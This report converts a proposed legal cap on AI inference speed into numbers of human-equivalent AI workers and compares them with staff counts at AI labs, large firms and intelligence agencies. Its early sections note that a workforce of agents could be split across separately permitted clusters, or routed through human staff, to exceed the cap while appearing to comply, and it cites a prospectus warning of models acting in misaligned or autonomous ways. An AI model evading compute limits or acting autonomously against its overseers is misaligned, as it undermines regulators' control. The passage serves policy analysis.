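# Human organization sizes as benchmarks for judging how many AI workers are dangerous

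## What an inference cap allows, counted in human workers

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence include an inference cap, a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. Inference is the running of a finished model, as distinct from training, the earlier process in which developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Proposals state the cap in arithmetic operations per second, which makes it hard to tell whether the permitted system resembles a small office or a large army. To make the cap easier to interpret, one can convert it into a number of human workers and compare that number with organizations whose size and power people already know. The conversion is rough because defensible methods give answers that differ sixtyfold.

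The standard unit of computing speed is the floating-point operation per second, written FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. Data centres mix several makes and generations of chip, so analysts often express their total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The research organization Epoch AI uses this unit to track the largest AI developers in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

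The AI workers in these counts are agents, which are models that take many steps towards a goal using software tools. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. A developer that has trained one model can run many copies of it at once, each on its own task, and the number of copies depends mostly on the computing available. People were estimating this number before anyone connected it to a cap. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on such estimates, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expected that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances of it". Another estimate it quotes put the number of copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around 300,000, each producing ten words a second.

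### A limit on each connected system

The cap converted here into human workers comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Aguirre argues that governments should impose a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s (a hundred billion billion operations a second) on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs, and a second limit of 10^27 operations on all the computing that goes into any one output, including training. He wants the two limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, by which he means AI far beyond human ability in every domain. He writes that a compute limit probably will not stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, so he also proposes liability and licensing rules.

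The inference cap applies to each AI system, which Aguirre describes as a system "of connected neural networks and other software", and not to a company or a country. A firm with enough chips could lawfully run twenty systems at the cap, provided they were separate. Under the test in his appendix, a computation counts toward an output if changing the computation's result could change the output. Two agents that read each other's messages are therefore part of one system, while two copies that answer unrelated customers are not. The test does not trace back past any point where a person has significantly changed the input, which might let a firm split one large workforce into several by routing the work through human staff. So any number of workers derived from the cap is an upper limit for one cooperating team, and a poor guide to how much AI labour a firm could command in total.

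Reporting would start at 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap. Aguirre very roughly equates that to 1,000 H100s running models, or to about 100 of Nvidia's newest chips as of early 2025, which would cost about $5 million. Clusters of fast-linked chips capable of that speed would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

One of the ways he suggests for enforcing the limit could miss some systems that meet his definition. Each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. That suits training, which currently needs very fast links between chips, but agents that cooperate by sending each other text need hardly any bandwidth. A workforce of such agents could spread over several permitted clusters and exceed the legal limit while each cluster appeared to comply.

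### Dividing the cap by a brain

The simplest conversion assumes that an AI worker needs as many FLOP/s as a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Dividing the cap by that figure gives the number of workers that could run at the same time. If that figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 100,000 workers.

The best-known defence of the 10^15 figure is Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, in which Joseph Carlsmith summarized an investigation for the foundation, which more than 30 experts advised on. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

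He put most weight on a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. He found it most plausible that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses every second. A very simple model of one such signal takes about one operation, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged that the same amount of computation would plausibly cover learning too, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms would not add much because they are mostly slower or less precise.

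Carlsmith also tried scaling up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate. An old estimate for the retina by the roboticist Hans Moravec scales to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. Newer neural-network models of the retina scale to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith took as weak evidence that his main range might be too low. Under a given cap, the number of workers falls in proportion as the estimate for the brain rises.

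| FLOP/s per brain | Origin of the figure | Workers running at once under 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of the range from nerve signals | 10 million |
| 10^15 | Level judged more likely than not to be enough | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | Top of the range from nerve signals | 1,000 |
| 10^20 | Top of the range from neural-network models of the retina | 1 |
| 10^21 | Level that the brain's tasks probably do not exceed | One tenth of a worker |

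The main range alone covers a factor of 10,000. Within it, Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller budgets more convincing than the arguments for larger ones. He was also asking what would be sufficient rather than what is necessary, and he compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better engineer would need. Both points suggest that 100,000 is more likely too low than too high, at least for a machine that uses its hardware as well as the brain uses its cells. But "given the right software" is a large condition. The division describes a hypothetical machine, because present AI models are not copies of the brain and neuroscience doesn't determine how many operations a language model uses for an hour's worth of useful work.

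It also leaves out working hours. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a machine that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The 100,000 brains under the cap would work as many hours as 420,000 employees. Counting holidays and sick leave raises the ratio slightly. Published estimates differ on whether they already include this adjustment, so anyone comparing a number of AI workers with an organization's headcount needs to know which kind of estimate they are using.

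### Counting tokens instead

The other conversion starts from what existing models do. Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Dividing the number of tokens a company's models produce in a day by the number that corresponds to a person's day of work gives a number of workers. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, using GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model.

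Epoch estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, around 480,000, to run models. It assumed that these chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their rated speed, because chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting for data or requests. On those assumptions, the chips could perform around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations for each token, so the chips could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

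Epoch then estimated the same quantity from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each, and customers who reach the model through their own software added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion a day. This is the same order of magnitude as the 980 trillion a month, or about 32 trillion a day, that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025.

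It is harder to estimate how many tokens a human worker's day is equivalent to. People think far more than they speak or write, so Epoch AI assumed a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch doubted. Its alternative was to compare finished work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has measured models on software tasks for which it knows how long skilled people take. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million. Dividing by those figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

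Combining the two approaches, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can do. Epoch said explicitly that it does not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because AI and people have different skills and models cannot do some human tasks however much computing they use. A worker-equivalent here measures an amount of activity and leaves out other things an employee brings, such as physical labor or a signature that a bank will accept.

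A later and more prominent estimate points the same way, but it adds little independent support because it builds on Epoch's calculation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computing could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers, if AI first reaches expert level in AI research at running costs like today's. The group includes academics and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

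### Fitting the token count to the cap

Epoch AI's figure describes OpenAI in autumn 2025, when the company's inference happened to be close to Aguirre's cap. OpenAI was performing 10^25 operations a day, or about 1.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s. If the cap counts operations actually performed, it allows slightly less than that, and the 7 million workers become about 6 million.

The 7 million workers become about 700,000 if the cap counts the rated speed of the chips, whether or not they are busy. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed, with numbers stored in eight bits, need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations. That implies about 2 x 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip at full speed. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would then have a rated speed of 9.6 x 10^20 FLOP/s, almost ten times the cap, so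 the cap would allow only about 50,000 of them.

Aguirre's text supports both readings. He defines the rate as the computing used to produce the next output divided by the time it took, which counts operations actually performed. For a network running steadily, he approximates this by the total speed of the cluster, which is much easier for a regulator to check. The approximation is off by a factor of about eight if chips idle as much as Epoch thinks they do. The result also depends on numerical precision. His rule of thumb that 1,000 H100s make 10^18 FLOP/s assumes half of each chip's eight-bit speed, and by that rule the cap would allow 100,000 H100s and about 1.5 million workers. A statute would have to settle these points in its definitions, because they change the permitted workforce more than most amendments to the cap's number would.

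The low count is 100,000 workers, based on the brain. The middle count is about 700,000, based on tokens and rated speed, and the high count is about 6 million, based on tokens and operations performed. None of these is a bound. Epoch's interval, scaled to the cap in the same way as the middle count, runs from about 40,000 to about 30 million. That somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because part of the interval comes from not knowing how much computing OpenAI had, whereas a cap fixes that amount. The high count assumes that GPT-5 uses many operations per token. If each token took 100 billion operations, the bottom of Epoch's range, then 19 trillion tokens used only a fifth of the 10^25 operations available, and the high count would be nearer 30 million.

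The low count of 100,000 differs from the other two in hours as well as method. Epoch AI compares a full day of machine output with eight hours of human thought, so its 7 million already includes a factor of three for longer hours. That figure assumes that people work seven days a week, and allowing for weekends would add another 40%. The 100,000 has no adjustment for working hours, which is partly why it is low. It suits comparisons of how many minds are active at one moment.

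Epoch describes the brain-based number as around 500 times smaller than its own, but the two figures it prints, 7 million and 100,000, differ by a factor of 70. If both figures assume eight-hour days, the difference falls to a factor of about 20, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either method.

### Sixteen chips

A far stricter limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organization that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

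At 2 x 10^15 FLOP/s each, 16 chips have a rated speed of 3.2 x 10^16 FLOP/s. By the brain method, that equals 32 workers running around the clock, or about 130 people on 40-hour weeks. The token method gives about 230, since 16 chips are one thirty-thousandth of OpenAI's 480,000. An unmonitored owner of the largest permitted cluster would command between a few dozen and a few hundred workers, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions under Aguirre's cap. Aguirre's cap allows about 3,000 times as much computing speed.

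The commentary on If Anyone Builds It bases MIRI's limit of 16 H100s on training and detection, not on the size of an AI workforce. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the size at which the treaty prohibits a training run, and very few private individuals own that many chips. Inspectors can easily find a site with 100,000 chips but would struggle below 100, so a limit under 16 would be even harder to police, although the commentary says it may have to fall to eight. Inside monitored facilities, the treaty lets owners keep running existing models with no cap on inference. MIRI's rule therefore restricts a hidden AI workforce tightly but a declared one hardly at all, while Aguirre's would hold a declared system to the same 10^20 FLOP/s as any other.

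### The count under a fixed cap

The number of AI workers allowed by a fixed cap in FLOP/s grows over time, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations or get more operations from the same chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several that are already in use: storing a model's numbers at lower precision, deleting parts of the model that contribute little, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text that the large one checks. Some of these raise the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. If the cap applies to rated speed, that improvement doesn't count against it, so the middle count moves towards the high one with no breach of the rule.

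MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites research estimating that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data seem to show a much faster trend. That research concerns training, and the cost of running a model may not fall at the same rate. Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate, in a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips, which don't increase the computing allowed under a limit on operations per second, so 13 is probably too high for this purpose. At threefold a year, the middle count of 700,000 would pass 6 million in about two years.

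Developers may instead spend the savings on larger models or longer reasoning, so that each worker-equivalent uses more computing and does better work. The number of tokens needed for a unit of useful work is also poorly measured, as the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out. Both token-based counts vary inversely with that number, so ten times as many tokens per working day would cut the high count to 600,000. The choice of model matters as much. An October 2026 estimate by Jason Li, also listed by Epoch AI, starts from the memory in AI chips, because memory as well as arithmetic limits how many agents a chip can serve. He estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Operators can also run fewer copies at higher speed. In AI 2027's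 *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

Aguirre anticipated this problem. He noted that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen 2.5-fold a year, and that if the most capable systems followed the same path, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He proposes an international agency with the power to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the agency would have to cut the limit by two thirds annually to hold the permitted workforce at 700,000. After four years the limit would be close to 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which he would at first have required only a report.

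## Company filings: staff of AI laboratories and large firms

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, are the obvious organizations to compare with a workforce of AI agents. Their staff work almost entirely on computers, as agents do, and some experts treat matching the number of AI researchers as a threshold for danger. Reliable staff numbers are scarce because most of these companies are private or belong to a larger group that publishes only a total. The available figures range from a regulated filing to remarks by unnamed sources.

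### Anthropic's filing

The most reliable staff count is Anthropic's. In November 2026 it became the first frontier laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. To do this in the United States, a company must first register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

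Anthropic's S-1 registration statement reported about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites page 228 of the filing for the same figure. The figure is Anthropic's own, since auditors check a company's accounts and not its headcount. But investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement, so Anthropic has a strong reason to report it accurately.

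The filing can also be used to check unofficial numbers. A company profile by Palazzolo, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, gave Anthropic around 3,000 employees in May 2026. If staff had grown at a steady rate between the two dates in the filing, Anthropic would have had about 3,700 by then. Either hiring sped up over the summer or the profile was out of date, and neither would be unusual for a company that doubles its staff about every eight months.

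The low count of 100,000 AI workers is about 19 times Anthropic's staff, or about 79 times if measured by hours worked. The token-based counts need little adjustment for hours. The middle count of 700,000 is about 130 times Anthropic's staff, and the high count of 6 million is about 1,100 times.

These ratios shrink quickly as laboratories hire. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, according to The Information. The low count would have been more than 1,000 times the company's size at the start of the year. A regulator who defined a dangerous AI workforce as some multiple of a frontier laboratory's staff would therefore also have to specify the year of the staff count.

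### The other laboratories

| Laboratory | Staff | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026 | Company statement in a regulated filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | Press reports |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,000 | 2025 | Press reports |
| Meta's AI unit | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Press reports |
| xAI | No reliable total | | Press reports about one team |
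| DeepSeek | Fewer than 200 | Early 2025 | Press reports |

OpenAI has made no comparable filing because, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, it doesn't plan to go public before 2027. The March reports described a plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If OpenAI had hired evenly towards that target, it would have had about 6,800 people at the end of September, but that projection from a reported plan is much less reliable than a count. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

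Alphabet and Meta, the public companies that own Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, give the headcount of the whole company in their annual reports. The figure for Meta's AI unit dates from just after Meta cut about 600 jobs there. Google DeepMind's figure is the least certain of the large ones, because people in other Google divisions also work on AI and reporters may differ on whom to count.

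Total headcount can be a very misleading guide to the size of an AI laboratory's research staff. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled and corrected the data for its models. Other laboratories buy much of this work from outside firms, so a total that included xAI's annotators would have made its research staff look far closer in size to its rivals' than it was. xAI's staff has since become harder to count because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes.

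DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with fewer than 200 staff, released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, which makes it harder to infer capability from headcount. It had advantages that headcount doesn't measure, including years of published research by larger laboratories to build on and a parent company, a hedge fund, that had bought thousands of AI chips. Catching up also takes fewer people than leading. Still, laboratories with broadly similar products differed in staff size by a factor of more than ten.

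In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, in a footnote to its count of digital workers, that the frontier laboratories employed around 10,000 people in total. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now employ 9,800, and adding the reported figures for Google DeepMind and Meta brings the total to almost 19,000. Some of these figures may be a year or more older than others, so the true total in late 2026 is probably higher.

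### How many of them build models

Epoch added that the number of AI researchers must be lower than its total, because not every employee is a researcher. A laboratory also employs lawyers, recruiters and a large sales force, who do little to improve the next model. Improving models is the labor that would matter if AI workers began to speed up AI progress.

The best evidence on the split between technical and other staff comes from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report that Anthropic released before its listing. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the technical share of Anthropic's staff fell from 61% to 56% over a year. The company kept hiring technical staff but expanded sales, finance and recruitment faster. With 5,300 employees, a 56% share is about 3,000 technical staff. Probably fewer than that build models, since "technical" presumably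 includes engineers who maintain customer products.

Author lists on technical reports are a cruder check. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors, roughly half of Google DeepMind's reported staff, although some of them work elsewhere in Google. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors. The large majority are researchers and engineers, who are listed separately from data annotators and business staff. Small laboratories seem to employ mostly researchers, and the share of researchers falls as they gain customers.

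If about half of the staff at the large laboratories are technical, the frontier industry has around 10,000 technical people. Epoch's figure, originally an estimate of total staff, is now a reasonable guess for technical staff alone. The low count is then about ten times the industry's technical staff and 33 times Anthropic's, and the middle count is about 70 times the industry's. An AI workforce of that size could fill every technical job at the frontier laboratories many times over, provided that the agents could do the jobs.

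The distinction between technical and other staff is also getting less useful. Financial Express reports that an Anthropic sales representative used AI to build a custom dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Coding-agent sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. The distinction holds up better for judging AI progress, because a salesperson who writes software for the sales team still isn't working on the next model.

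### Retailers and technology companies

Epoch used the world's largest employer as its benchmark for digital workers. That is Walmart, although a few defence ministries are larger. The table below uses company annual reports for fiscal years that ended in June 2024 for Microsoft and January 2025 for Walmart and Nvidia, and that cover 2024 for the other firms. Some of these firms have since hired or cut thousands of people, but those changes are small compared with the sixtyfold gap between the low and high counts.

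| Company | Staff | Low count (100,000) as a multiple of staff | Middle count (700,000) | High count (6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 19 | 130 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia | 36,000 | 2.8 | 19 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 183,000 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 33 |
| Microsoft | 228,000 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 26 |
| Amazon | 1.56 million | 0.06 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Walmart | 2.1 million | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

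The middle count is about a third of Walmart's workforce and the high count is nearly three times its workforce. We can infer very little about danger from these comparisons, because most of Walmart's employees stock shelves, serve customers or move goods, and they have to be in a particular building to do it. The company had more than 10,000 stores, or around 200 employees per store. A shop assistant in Ohio can't help a busy store in Texas, let alone work on a single project with two million colleagues. AI agents can't do most of this work without robots, and an hour of stocking shelves has no obvious equivalent in tokens.

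The cap, in contrast, applies to one connected system. The closest human comparison is the number of people who can work together on the same problem. By that standard, Walmart is thousands of small teams that share an owner, a supply chain and a head office. Its power comes largely from its money and logistics. A hostile actor that commanded all of its staff would have many people in many places, which is worrying in its own way, but would be no closer to designing a weapon or a better AI model.

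Amazon falls in between. Most of its 1.56 million employees work in warehouses and delivery, but in 2025 it also had about 350,000 corporate staff, who mostly do work that could be done at a desk anywhere. The low count is less than a third of Amazon's corporate staff. The middle count is twice its corporate staff but less than half of its total staff.

The technology companies are better comparisons because some of them break down their staff by function. Microsoft had 81,000 of its 228,000 employees in product research and development in 2024. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, had about 27,000 of its 36,000 employees in research and development. The low count slightly exceeds Microsoft's development staff and is almost four times Nvidia's. These employees design complicated products on computers, in teams that have to coordinate, and readers can picture their combined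 output.

A laboratory's headcount is an even more useful benchmark, because its staff do the work whose acceleration worries many researchers, and they use the same tools as agents. It also suggests how few people it takes to create a serious risk. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and the first, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A company of a few thousand people built those models. Headcount alone does not determine the risk, since Walmart has about 400 times as many employees and nobody proposes to cap their number.

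One weakness of this argument is that any danger from AI laboratories comes from what they make, and their staff numbers were never chosen to mark a threshold. Nothing relevant changes between 4,000 and 5,300 employees. The headcount shows that a group of this size, with enough money and chips, can build frontier AI, but not whether a smaller group could. DeepSeek's example suggests that a group a tenth as large might be able to.

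### Skill, contractors and computing power

The conversion from computing power to workers weights every unit of activity equally, as a headcount does every employee. Under the conversions used for the cap, an H100 chip supports about two workers by the brain method and about 14 by the token method. Anthropic's technical staff of about 3,000 would then correspond to 1,500 chips by the brain method or about 200 by the token method, and 200 chips cost around $6 million in 2025. Those 200 chips running GPT-5 could not have replaced Anthropic's engineers, because GPT-5 could not do the hardest parts of building a frontier model.

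Payroll costs don't measure skill well either. Anthropic's personnel expenses reached $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, almost six times those of a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that $1.9 billion of the increase came from stock-based compensation and only $510 million from cash pay. A higher company valuation can raise the recorded cost of paying engineers in shares without any change in their skill. Seniority may be a more useful sign. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its technical departments since early 2025. Around a third of the machine learning managers the company surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. The same number of technical staff therefore represents more experience than it did two years ago.

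The employee counts in company filings usually leave out contractors. In 2019 Google reportedly had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers, more than its 102,000 employees. AI laboratories use outside firms to write training examples and grade models' answers, and those firms usually employ the workers. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller providers, whose technicians keep its models running but aren't its employees. A self-sufficient Anthropic would need a much larger staff. An AI workforce would also depend, at least for now, on people who run power stations and replace broken chips, and a count of worker-equivalents leaves them out too.

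The payroll also omits AI agents, although by August 2026 the agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees.

Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, 2.8 times what it spent on personnel. That is $1.7 million per employee in six months, even when divided among the 5,300 employees it had three months later. Much of this computing answers customers' requests, so a researcher has less than this available for experiments, but the total doesn't show how much less.

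Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, or about $170 million per current employee. About half of the total falls due by 2030. A rival that hired 5,300 equally good people would match Anthropic's headcount, but without contracts on that scale it would still be a much weaker laboratory.

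## Official statements, leaks and estimates: state cyber units and intelligence agencies

AI laboratories are a natural benchmark for AI workers that build better AI, but for those that hack or spy, the closer comparison is the staff of state cyber units and intelligence agencies, who break into foreign networks, intercept messages and analyse what they collect. Much of that work happens at a computer, so AI agents could in principle do it. Staff numbers are harder to find for these agencies than for companies that file prospectuses. Some governments publish partial figures, and leaks have revealed a few more. For China, North Korea, Israel and Russia, the public mostly relies on estimates by rivals, journalists and researchers.

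The figures also differ in whom they include. A total for an agency usually covers accountants and recruiters as well as spies, and often leaves out contractors. A total for a country's "cyber forces" may cover only the people who attack networks, or may also include the staff who run the military's email. Official counts of US cyber forces range from about 5,000 to 70,000, depending on which of these groups they include.

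### Counts that governments publish

The US military started building its Cyber Mission Force in 2012 to carry out operations on computer networks under Cyber Command, its headquarters for such operations. The force reached full operational capacity in 2018 with 133 teams and around 6,200 people, an average of 47 per team, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The government authorized up to 14 more teams in 2022, and most of them now exist, according to DefenseScoop's *12 of 14 new cyber mission force teams now established*. Some teams attack, others defend military networks, and support teams supply analysis and planning, so only part of the force consists of hackers in the ordinary sense.

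The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, produced a much broader count. Its auditors had to compile it themselves because the Department of Defense had no system that recorded who worked on cyber operations. They began with 134 organizations and then discovered another 360. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) reported that 434 organizations conducted cyber operations at the end of 2024, with 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors.

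Most of these people are not hackers. The auditors counted everyone assigned to a relevant unit, whatever their job, and more than 20,000 of them were in Air Force communications squadrons, which run the service's own networks. Cyber Command and the units aligned with it had 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors. The Cyber Mission Force teams had 5,113 staff, about one in twelve of the total, and 87 contractors. The total omits some people, including more than 3,000 posts for sailors who run networks aboard ships and the cyber staff of Special Operations Command, whose numbers the military classifies.

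GAO's count of 5,113 is lower than the 2018 figure of 6,200, although the force has added teams since then. Vacancies probably explain part of the difference, because GAO counted only filled posts, while the 6,200 began as a staffing plan. A Pentagon official told the Senate that the 133 teams would have nearly 6,200 military and civilian personnel "once fully manned", in testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. The stated strength of a military unit can therefore include empty posts.

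Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 a day. We can't tell from the total how large each mission was, but Cyber Command's 14,542 people could not have run so many if the typical mission had occupied more than a small share of them for long.

Britain publishes staff numbers for its three main intelligence agencies but keeps their individual budgets secret. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives the figures for 31 March 2024. GCHQ, which intercepts communications and protects networks, had 7,549 staff. MI5, the domestic security service, had 5,665, and MI6, which spies abroad, had 3,934. The agencies supply these numbers to the committee, whose members are parliamentarians who oversee the agencies and see secret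 material. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one person, which makes them easy to compare with worker-equivalents. They exclude contractors, and the published report also withholds contractor costs.

The report also shows roughly how the agencies divide their effort. GCHQ devoted 12% to corporate services such as finance, 11% to IT, 19% to engineering and 19% to what it calls capability exploitation. The remaining 39%, equivalent to about 2,900 people, went to cyber security and to missions such as counter-terrorism and offensive cyber operations. The government withholds the split between the two. MI6 assigned 35% of its effort, or about 1,400 people, to its main operational activities and nearly as much to operational support.

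The National Cyber Force, Britain's unit for offensive cyber operations, has no published headcount. Steed (2021), in *The National Cyber Force*, wrote that the government hoped to reach 3,000 personnel within a decade, and that it was unclear how many would come from GCHQ and how many from the armed forces. According to ITPro's *UK's National Cyber Force will be based in Samlesbury*, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, spoke only of "thousands" of hackers and analysts by 2030, and his ministry declined to say more, citing operational security. The Record, a cyber security news site, has since described the force as understaffed. Its true size is probably well below 3,000. Because the force draws staff from GCHQ and MI6, adding its headcount to theirs could count some people twice.

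### The leaked American budget

The United States does not publish staff numbers for the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The best public figures come from a budget request for the 2013 fiscal year that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked to the Washington Post. The Independent reported that the request covered 16 agencies with 107,035 employees. The CIA had 21,575, up more than 25% in a decade, according to SecurityWeek. About 35,000 people worked in the programme that contains the NSA and the code-breaking units of the armed services.

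These numbers are more trustworthy than an outsider's estimate. The agencies prepared them for the lawmakers who approve their budgets and did not expect the public to see them, so they had little reason to use them to mislead foreign governments. The numbers' main weakness is their age. The total of 107,035 also leaves out tens of thousands of contractors in supporting roles, though it includes 21,800 contract employees, according to The Washington Times (2013). Subtracting those contract employees leaves about 85,000 government staff.

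The NSA had around 39,000 civilian and military employees in 2024, according to a document hosted by the state of Maryland, where the agency is based. It then shed about 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, voluntary departures and paid resignations, according to three unnamed people quoted in Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That would leave about 37,000, though the agency classifies the true number. If both figures are about right, the NSA is still at least as large as it was in 2013.

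The CIA's present size is harder to estimate. The Record reported in 2025 that the government planned to cut an estimated 1,200 CIA positions. Subtracting them from the 2013 figure of 21,575 gives about 20,400, but that assumes the agency's size did not change between 2013 and the cuts. The 2013 figure is still good enough to show that the CIA has tens of thousands of employees.

Much of an agency's strength lies outside its payroll. The budget request was for $52.6 billion, or about $490,000 for each of the 107,035 employees, much of it for satellites, computers and contractors' services. In Britain, staff pay came to £1.49 billion in the 2023/24 financial year, less than a third of the £4.87 billion spent from the account that funds MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. An AI workforce as large as the NSA would not have the NSA's listening stations or its legal power to demand data from American companies.

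### Estimates of Chinese, North Korean, Israeli and Russian staff

Published estimates of China's cyber forces range from about 20,000 to 180,000 people. Zecurion, a Moscow security company, estimated 20,000 in 2017, and Taiwan's National Security Bureau put the number above 100,000 in 2013. The Daily Beast published the highest figure in 2010, attributing it to a classified FBI report. That figure included 30,000 military personnel and 150,000 private-sector computer experts. Without the private-sector experts, the highest estimate would be close to the lowest, so much of the disagreement is about whom to count.

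Deciding whom to count is especially difficult in China because companies do some of the state's hacking. Documents leaked in February 2024 showed that i-Soon, a private Chinese firm, sold stolen data and hacking services to ministries and police forces. An analyst could reasonably count all of i-Soon's staff, only those who worked on state contracts, or none.

Military reorganizations have also made cyber units harder to count. From 2015 to 2024, China's military kept its cyber units in the Strategic Support Force, which also launched satellites and ran electronic warfare. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimated the force's strength at 145,000 in the early 2020s. That figure includes the crews of satellite launch sites, so it is not a count of Chinese hackers. In April 2024 China dissolved the force and created a separate Cyberspace Force,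 for which it has published no staff number.

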